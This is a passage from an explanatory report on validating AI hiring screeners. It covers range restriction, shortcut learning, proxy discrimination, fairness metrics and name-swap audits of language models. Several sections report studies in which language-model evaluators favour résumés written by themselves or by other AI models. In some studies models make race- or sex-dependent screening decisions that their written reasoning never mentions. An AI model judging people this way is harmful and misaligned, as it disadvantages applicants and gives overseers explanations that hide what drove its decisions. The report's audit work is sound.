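Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores. If r is 0.20 and u is 1.5, the numerator is 0.30 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.04 + 0.09), or about 1.025, so R is about 0.29. The formula assumes that the employer selected people on the score itself, that outcomes rise with scores in a straight line, and that outcomes vary equally around that line at every score.

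The result depends heavily on u, which researchers often have to guess. Most validation studies test current employees, whom the employer chose by some other method. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculate that choosing employees this way usually narrows the range of test scores very little. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, u is 1.67, and a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.32. If it hires the top half by another method that correlates 0.5 with the test, u is about 1.09, and the same correlation becomes only 0.22.

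Sackett and colleagues argue that for decades researchers took large values of u from the few studies that reported one and applied them to all the rest. One influential 1983 analysis of a general aptitude test used a u of 1.5, as in the example above. A later set of 264 comparable studies gave 1.06, which would raise 0.20 only to 0.21. When Sackett and colleagues removed or reduced the corrections they distrusted, the average validity of most selection methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20. They acknowledge that they had used the old approaches and taught them to their students.

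*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that this goes too far the other way, because not knowing how much selection narrowed the scores doesn't mean that it had no effect. The paper also cites evidence that the narrowing depends on the test. Hires' scores are typically more than 90% as widely spread as applicants' on personality tests, but only between 70% and 80% on cognitive tests. In their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues say that they do favour a correction when researchers have the information to make it.

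Both sides expect stronger restriction when a new tool closely resembles the one it replaces, such as a computer game that measures the same ability as an old written test. The same would apply to a screener that looks for the same things as the bank's recruiters. If the bank kept the résumés of everyone it rejected, it can run the screener on all 10,000 and calculate u directly, which most of the studies in this dispute could not do. The estimate would still be rough, because the recruiters did not select on the screener's score.

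Selection sometimes makes little difference to measured validity. Fine (2025) compared the validity of one assessment among incumbents and applicants, using consumer samples of 2,942 and 2,880 from two large financial institutions, and found no significant difference. The applicant groups had no restriction of range. Because the samples were consumers, the result is only indirect evidence about hiring.

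The correction would not help with the career gaps. When u is above 1, the formula makes a positive correlation larger, so it can only fix an understatement. The screener's measured performance on people with gaps was overstated because of recommendations that were not in its input.

### When people adapt to the target

A target that works at launch can become less useful later. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. If the bank starts rewarding supervisors for the share of new staff they rate "good", ratings will probably rise even if staff handle calls no better. The next version of the screener will then train on the inflated ratings. If the bank instead judges its recruiters by how long new staff stay, recruiters may start to prefer applicants with no other job options.

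Applicants can also adapt to the system that screens them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated résumé screening by language models in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. It compared human-written résumé summaries with versions the screening model wrote from the same content. On average across three models, candidates with the model's version were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. An applicant who knows which model an employer uses can therefore gain an advantage without being better at the job. If most applicants do this, the model's preference will mainly disadvantage those who write their own résumés.

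The bank can't detect any of this with its 200 test files, because they come from people who applied before there was a screener to tailor their applications to.

### Choosing and checking a better target

Coston and colleagues recommend starting with the question the organisation would ask an oracle that knew the future. The bank might ask, "Will this person solve callers' problems and treat them decently?" It can then work out where each outcome it has on record would differ from the oracle's answer, and for which groups the difference would be largest. The bank may also find that it wants several things at once. A screener that improves one of them can make the overall result worse, for example if agents who close calls quickly also leave more callers angry.

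Testing whether a conclusion holds across different proxy outcomes, as Liu and colleagues suggest, provides a partial check. The bank could use complaints and tenure as well as ratings. Agreement between measures is most convincing when they have different faults, since two supervisors' ratings may agree because both dislike the same accent.

Later outcomes also help, but someone has to link them to the hiring records. *Decision Traces* (2026) did this for insurance agents and found that résumé keywords employers treat as signs of experience were associated with worse outcomes. An employer that looked only at its hiring software could not have noticed this.

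The bank learns nothing from this about people it never hires. To learn about them, it has to give a chance to some applicants it would otherwise reject. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied a version of this idea in *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone.

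The researchers built two models to choose whom to interview. The conventional model picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. Suppose an applicant with a familiar background has an estimated chance of 20%, with a plausible range of 17% to 23%. Another applicant, with an unusual background, has an estimate of 18% and a range of 8% to 28%. The conventional model picks the first applicant, and the exploring model picks the second because the top of the range is higher. If applicants similar to the second then do badly at interview, the exploring model lowers its estimate for them.

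| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but the conventional one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring model more than doubled the recruiters' share, but led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional one.

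The study had its own selective labels, since it used old records and many of the applicants the models selected had never been interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated how those people would have fared by looking at interviewed applicants with similar résumés. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something that the data missed. But the company had assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests the recruiters had not noticed anything extra.

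The models also predicted a proxy, whether the company would hire someone, so they would reproduce any prejudice its interviewers had. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had job performance ratings. Among the 180 hires whose ratings the researchers could analyse, those whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get a top rating, while higher model scores were associated with slightly better ratings or had no clear relationship to them. The sample is too small and too selected to settle how well recruiters or the models predict job performance.

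The bank could go further and hire some low scorers. It takes on about 200 people a year and might fill 20 of those places at random from applicants below the cut-off who meet the basic requirements. A year after hiring them, it would have its first 20 ratings of low scorers. If 8 of the 20 were rated "good", it would estimate that 40% of all such applicants would be good, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. After five years of such hiring, it would have 100 ratings, and the standard error would be about 5 points.

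## How can a system score well for the wrong reasons?

If the bank hires some low scorers, it will learn how often its screener is wrong about them, but not why the screener scores anybody high or low. The screener may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not properly relevant to the task. Relying on such cues raises the score on a held-out test from the same source, so the test won't reveal the problem.

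### How a shortcut passes the test

Suppose a job centre near the bank runs a good course in telephone work and gives everyone who finishes it the same résumé template. Of the bank's 1,000 past hires, 250 used the template, and supervisors rated 80% of them "good", compared with 53% of the other 750. Because the template's headings are correlated with good ratings, the learning algorithm produces a screener that gives extra points to any résumé that has them.

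The 200 test files come from the same pile. About 50 of them have the template, and 40 of those 50 belong to well-rated staff. A system that looked only at the headings would get an AUC of 0.60 on this test. Then somebody puts the template online, and every applicant starts using it. The headings no longer distinguish anyone, so that system's AUC falls to 0.5. If the bank keeps testing on its old files, it will still see 0.60.

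Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured a shortcut like this in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. Its AUC was much lower on Mount Sinai's images alone (0.805) and on the NIH's alone (0.733) than on the two combined. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Much of the network's success on that test therefore came from telling the two hospital systems apart.

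Another network, trained to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

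| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more useful the shortcut was, the better the network did on its own test and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. In two of five comparisons, the networks did about as well on images from an outside hospital as on their own held-out images. These networks are old, but a stronger one could detect a metal token just as easily.

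Training and testing at a single hospital wouldn't have solved the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Because pneumonia was more common on the wards, a network could use those differences to help predict it without detecting signs of the disease. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images afterwards.

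### Equal scores, different systems

The X-ray network scored higher because it used the shortcut. A test can also fail to distinguish a system that uses a shortcut from one that doesn't. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out data.

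In the bank's files, everyone with the template also took the course and listed it. Suppose one version of the screener gives ten points for the course, and another gives ten points for the template's headings. Each test file gets the same score from both versions, so both have an AUC of 0.74. But a new applicant who took the course and wrote their own résumé would get the ten points only from the first version. An applicant who copied the template without taking the course would get them only from the second. The bank would want the first version, but its test can't show which version it has.

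Something the developers consider trivial, such as the random numbers that set the system's starting point, may determine which version they get. D'Amour and colleagues varied such choices in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and patient records. In every area, they found systems that matched on the ordinary test but differed on "stress tests", which check particular behaviour that matters in use. A vendor that retrains its model every month may therefore deliver a screener that treats applicants differently from the previous one, even after confirming that the AUC hasn't changed.

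The remedy depends on the problem. If a cue such as the hospital's signature raises the test score, removing it lowers the score. In an underspecified case, developers may be able to get a better system without lowering the score, but they have to test for the behaviour they want.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case in hiring is a tool Amazon built for itself. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes software that Amazon began developing in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men.

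The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. A skill that nearly all candidates list does little to separate them, even if it is essential. The models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

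By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It edited the programs to treat certain terms neutrally, but people who spoke to Reuters said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

Removing the bias would not have made the tool worth using, because it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and its results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

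Accounts differ on how much Amazon relied on its recruiting tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The story is good evidence of what such models can learn, but Dastin reports no test scores and no count of women who lost out, so it gives little basis for judging how much harm this one did.

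### Why deleting gender does not delete its traces

Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (American Civil Liberties Union) that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Few of Amazon's engineers had presumably attended women's colleges, so naming one made a résumé look less like theirs. The college's name was a proxy feature, a measurable stand-in for a protected trait.

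Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose half of the bank's applicants are women, and the bank deletes gender from every file. Three details remain, such as a sport, a college subject and a favourite verb, and each appears on 60% of women's résumés and 30% of men's. Given any one of these details, the chance that the applicant is a woman is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. If the details occur independently within each sex, the chance given all three is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.3³), or 89%. If the bank's supervisors underrate women, the screener can predict the supervisors' ratings better by giving lower scores to résumés with these details, even though it has no record of anyone's gender.

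Résumés written by AI can carry traces of the candidate's gender even when they don't state it. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for candidates whose gender was assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the candidate's gender with 81% accuracy. The candidates were invented, so the figure may not hold for real applicants.

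The bank could delete every detail that correlates with gender, but it would lose useful information. If more women than men have worked in call centres before, that experience is a proxy for gender and also relevant to the job. Someone has to decide which details the bank should use, because a correlation with gender doesn't show whether a detail is relevant to the job.

### Changing what should not matter

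Changing an irrelevant detail of a résumé, such as its typeface, can reveal that a system relies on shortcuts. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Employers could use these products to rank applicants by how closely they matched an ideal candidate.

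The participants were 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. The researchers submitted different versions of the students' material and correlated the resulting scores for each personality trait. Their bare minimum for decisions about individuals was a correlation of 0.90, which they took from a standard work on psychological testing.

| What changed | Crystal, lowest and highest trait | Humantic AI, lowest and highest trait |
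|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |

For two students, Crystal's score for "steadiness" roughly doubled, from about 30 to about 60, when the résumé was a PDF instead of plain text. For two others, it roughly halved. Humantic AI handled file formats well, but when it found a LinkedIn address in a résumé, it appeared to use the profile instead. The researchers ran the résumés with and without the address about four months apart, so part of the difference in scores may come from changes to the software or the profiles. Some difference is also reasonable because a LinkedIn profile contains different information from a résumé. But both products let employers compare people scored from a résumé with people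 scored from a LinkedIn profile.

Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI advertised between 80% and 100%, but neither explained how it had measured accuracy. The researchers spent about $3,000 on subscriptions for the audit and did not need the companies' cooperation or any data on job performance. Their sample was small and specialised, and the products may have changed since 2021.

A résumé screener can give stable scores without reliably identifying the stronger candidate. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations, at three levels of qualification. They produced each résumé as bullet points, as paragraphs, with padding, with AI polish, and with the jumbled text that file conversion can cause. Automatic checks removed versions that changed the candidate's qualifications.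 The best of the small language models they tested gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs, but changes in presentation altered the result of 29.6% of comparisons. A simple keyword matcher changed its result in only 4.0% of comparisons, partly because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases, but it gave the stronger candidate the higher score in just 48.8% of pairs.

Not every change of result was a mistake. Some corrected an earlier error, and in a fifth of the pairs the candidates were at the same level, so neither order was clearly right.

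### Models that prefer their own writing

Who wrote the résumé should not matter either, if the facts are the same. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found in a shortlisting simulation that applicants who used the screener's own model had a large advantage. The researchers also tested this preference directly. They had language models write new summaries for 2,245 résumés from before such tools were common, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, they found that the larger models' self-preference ranged from 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so 82% means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The researchers also compared three of the models with human raters, and these models consistently chose their own summaries even when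 the raters thought the human one was better.

A model can prefer AI-written text without preferring its own. In the same study, GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model judging hard cases will sometimes favour its own bad answer simply because it judges badly. The paper proposes checking how often the model favours equally bad answers from a similar model, and counting only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

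Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, ran a broader test in which every applicant used AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer scored an average of 0.45 points above the average writer. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. With the CV included, the strongest preference any evaluator showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

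The researchers also gave the stronger half of the candidates letters from one model and the weaker half letters from another. In the worst pairing, this pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Random variation and overlapping scores displaced about two of the 25 even when everyone used the same model. The effect is modest compared with the one in the 2025 study, but the experiment left out people who write their own letters, for whom it would probably be larger. Small models that applicants can run free on a laptop ranked last, so people who can't pay for a better one could be at a disadvantage.

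Style explained most of the preference. All nine evaluators favored letters that closely matched the wording of the job advertisement, and other measurable features, such as readability, explained most of the remaining preference. Applicants can easily create a close match. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, simulated this with real résumés, ranking candidates by similarity to the job posting. A single AI rewrite replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20. Checks against the originals flagged between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences as unsupported. Replacing or removing those claims undid nearly all of the improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five were still displaced. Checking every fact would therefore not restore the original ranking, although similarity to a posting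 may not have been a good way to find the best candidates anyway.

Employers can reduce a model's preference for its own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text reduced its bias from 82% to 61%. Having it vote with two much smaller models reduced the bias to 30%. The smaller models may be worse at recognising a good résumé, so the employer would need to check that the three models together still pick good ones.

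### What changing one input cannot reveal

If two résumés differ in only one respect and their scores differ by more than the system's random variation, the change to the résumé caused the gap in scores. This comparison gives strong evidence about the cue the tester changed, but not about cues nobody thought to test. An auditor who swapped men's and women's first names on Amazon's résumés would have missed the effect of the word "executed".

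The result can also depend on the measure. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, added signs of traits such as age or disability to the résumés of 100 invented candidates. Scores and shortlists stayed within the study's limits, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral baseline, so rankings can change for reasons other than the trait. The researchers also warn that a language model asked to add one trait may unintentionally make the candidate seem more or less qualified. If the same model family writes and scores the résumés, a preference for its own style can distort the result too.

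People may also disagree about what is irrelevant. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred résumés expressing trust in AI to sceptical ones. The sceptical versions were professional and stressed checking and human oversight. An employer might value enthusiasm for AI in some jobs, but caution would be more useful in many others.

### When an unexplained cue still predicts

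An employer could reply that a cue can predict performance without an obvious reason. Converting a PDF to plain text doesn't change the applicant, but people who send PDFs might still be better workers on average. An input-change test can't rule this out, because it shows only that the score depends on the format. To find out whether the format predicts performance, the employer has to compare the job performance of people who sent different formats.

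This is a reasonable reply, and it would be wasteful to reject every useful correlation until somebody explains it. But the correlation has to hold where the employer will use it. In the mixed X-ray test, the hospital a patient came from predicted pneumonia very well, but it didn't help distinguish between patients within Indiana.

A cue also has to stay reliable after people react to its use. Suppose the bank's next applicants include 100 graduates of the telephone course, who all use the template, and 300 other people who copied it. If 80 of the graduates and 160 of the copiers would do well, the success rate among template users would fall from 80% to 60%, but the screener would still give the template as many points as before. Completing the course would still be a good sign, so it helps to find out why a cue works.

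A cue can be reliable across test sets and still fail in the cases where the decision matters most. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube doctors use to treat it. A network that relies on the tube might do well on images from any hospital, because doctors everywhere use them. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, since they have not been treated and don't have a tube yet.

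A cue's predictive power doesn't justify using it if the target is biased. If supervisors at every branch underrate women, the word "women's" on a résumé will predict low ratings at every branch, year after year.

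## How can a system pass a bias test and still discriminate?

Suppose the bank adjusts the screener because the first month's impact ratio was 0.70. Over the following months, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the screener advances 20% of the men and 17% of the women. The ratio is 17/20, or 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The bank also checks race. Half of the applicants of each sex are white and half are Black, and the screener advances 20% of white applicants and 17% of Black applicants, so the ratio is again 0.85.

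| Share passed on | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| Women | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| All | 20% | 17% | 18.5% |

The screener advanced 110 of the 500 white women (22%) but only 60 of the 500 Black women (12%), a ratio of about 0.55. Neither of the bank's tests detected this, because white women raise the average for women and Black men raise the average for Black applicants. Researchers call a disadvantage that falls on a combination of traits "intersectional", and the bank can find it only by calculating a rate for each combination.

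The groups soon get small, though. If the bank also splits its applicants by age and job, it may end up comparing two groups of 50. Even if the bank selected 18% of applicants at random, the ratio between two such groups' selection rates would fall below 0.80 more than half the time.

Small gaps can also compound over several stages. If a résumé screen, a game and a video interview each have an impact ratio of 0.85, each passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85³, or about 0.61. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that regulations leave it unclear which stage an employer should measure.

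### Equal selection rates without merit

With enough applicants, a lottery would pass all of these tests, including the one for Black women. Equal selection rates therefore can't show that a system assesses ability equally well in every group.

For example, a screener might pick the best 20% of men and a random 20% of women because nearly all the files it learned from were men's. Its impact ratio would be 1, but a man in the top fifth would be certain to get through, while an equally good woman would have a one in five chance. To detect this, the bank would have to calculate the AUC separately for men and women.

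### When measures of fairness conflict

The bank might decide to compare errors instead of selection rates. Suppose supervisors would rate 500 of 1,000 male applicants "good" and 300 of 1,000 female applicants. The screener advances 80% of the people who would get a good rating and 20% of those who would not, whether they are men or women, so its error rates are the same for both.

| | Men | Women |
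|---|---|---|
| Passed on, would be rated "good" | 400 | 240 |
| Passed on, would not be | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of those passed on who would be rated "good" | 80% | 63% |

The screener's error rates are equal for men and women, but its impact ratio is 0.76, so it fails the four-fifths rule. A passing score is also a less reliable sign of good performance for women, since 63% of the women who pass would do well, compared with 80% of the men. If the bank lowers the cut-off for women until the selection rates match, the share of selected women who would do well will normally fall below 63%. If it raises the cut-off for women until that share reaches 80%, it will reject more women who would do well.

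This isn't an accident of the numbers. Let p be the share of a group who would be rated "good", t the share of those people who get through, and f the share of the others who get through. The share of successful applicants who would be rated "good" is then

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the screener never advances anyone who would do badly (f = 0). Even a perfect screener would advance 500 men and 300 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. Sharma and Molamohammadi call the general result the fairness impossibility theorem.

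Recorded outcomes often do differ this much. In the standard census dataset used in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have high incomes. Barach's auditing tool finds decisions that would change if the applicant's sex, race or age were different. Reversing the effect of those traits improved the impact ratio but did not bring it to 0.80, because education, working hours and type of employer correlate with those traits.

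Data can help the bank choose between the measures but can't settle the choice on its own. If fewer women get good ratings because supervisors are prejudiced, the "errors" in the table are partly the supervisors' mistakes, and there is a strong case for equal selection rates. If the women who apply have less experience of the work, equal rates would put forward more people who are likely to struggle. People who agree about the cause can still disagree about whether good applicants, weaker applicants or the bank's callers should bear the consequences of mistakes. The four-fifths rule is one American answer, but according to *Applied and Filtered*, neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent numerical threshold.

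### Simple tests and realistic use

Many employers will never choose a measure themselves, because they rely on the bias tests run by a language model's developer. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether such tests predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. They call the usual ones "trick tests" because the questions are contrived to bring out stereotypes. One test gives the model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" refers to. It then changes "he" to "she" to see whether the model answers correctly less often.

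The researchers compared three measures of bias on trick tests with the same measures on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English. They tested seven models from two families. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on all three trick-test measures. On the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. The realistic tasks didn't agree much with one another either, so low bias in bedtime stories did not reliably predict low bias in the language exercises. The models are old, and none of the tasks involved hiring.

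Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real IT résumés with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a short, generic prompt, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about two percentage points or less, so earlier researchers had concluded that such instructions work.

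The researchers then made the prompt more like one an employer might write by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, went from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases weren't the cause.

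Small changes to the instructions had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers instead tested the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also showed a gap. Reading the models' explanations didn't help detect the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés depended on the race or sex that the name suggested, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

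Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal numbers. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as a "race direction". During screening, they moved each new list to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 3.7 points. A firm that pastes résumés into ChatGPT can't use this method because it doesn't have access to the model's internal numbers.

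Their prompts were still simpler than real ones, and most lacked a detailed job description, so an employer may not see exactly the same gaps. But a vendor who tested only the generic prompt would have reported almost no bias.

### Why name-swap studies disagree

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models, and their results conflict.

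In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) added names to more than 500 résumés and used three models to measure how closely each résumé matched a job description. They then looked at whose résumés were in the closest 10%. Résumés with white names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests, and those with Black names in 8.6%. In comparisons among men, résumés with white names did better in every test. These percentages are shares of tests and don't show how large the gaps were, since a small gap can be statistically significant.

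The result also depended on how common the names were. To mirror the American population, the researchers had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they switched to white names that were only as common as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding to familiarity as well as race. Applicants with rare names would still be at a disadvantage, but knowing the cause matters for fixing the problem.

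Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found gaps in the other direction. They obtained real applications, including transcripts of video interviews, from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight chatbot models rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white one.

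The impact ratios for the original applications changed with the pass mark. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often. With a pass mark of 3, all groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates are imprecise, but an employer who sees such figures before setting the pass mark can pick one that produces the bias test result they want.

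*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, and the models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and it favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap on either race or gender.

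The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan used models that measure similarity between texts, while the other two studies used chatbots, which developers train further to behave acceptably. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this extra training overcorrected for bias. Gao and colleagues suggest something similar and think later models have moved back towards neutrality. Neither group tested the explanation, and the claim of a reversal since 2023 depends on one model from that year.

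Even that model gives mixed results. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names in the study by Gao and colleagues, but women and minorities in the study by Gaebler and colleagues. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from early 2024, asked for a written summary and a score instead of one word, and gave the model full applications for teaching jobs. Any of these differences could have affected the results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other résumé-screening studies that used an identical version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

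Bias can also vary by industry. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. A model that favours women on average may still treat some minority applicants badly. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

Names can still affect individual decisions when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 of its 24,024 Black–white pairs, or 7.4%. It favoured the white name in 871 of them and the Black name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. GPT-3.5, which showed a clear bias, gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs. Some of these differences may come from particular names or from instability in the model, but someone else gaining an interview doesn't help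 the applicant who lost one.

A comparison between groups can also miss an effect that all of them share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested the same résumés with and without names. One model marked down an underqualified résumé whenever it had a Black, Hispanic or white name. Another gave a well-qualified résumé a higher score when it had a man's or a woman's name.

Deleting names from résumés does not necessarily hide applicants' race or gender from a hiring system. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. Karvonen and Marks also found that, when anonymous résumés mentioned a college alumni group, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those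 linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Experiments with invented names can't show what happens when software, staff and employers all influence the result. *Applied and Filtered* examined this at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into search terms. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns a list of matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer makes the final choice.

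Overall, the process appeared to treat women fairly. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the auditors found a different pattern in the shortlists when they divided them by type of job and candidate.

| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
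| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | no significant difference | | 1.01 |
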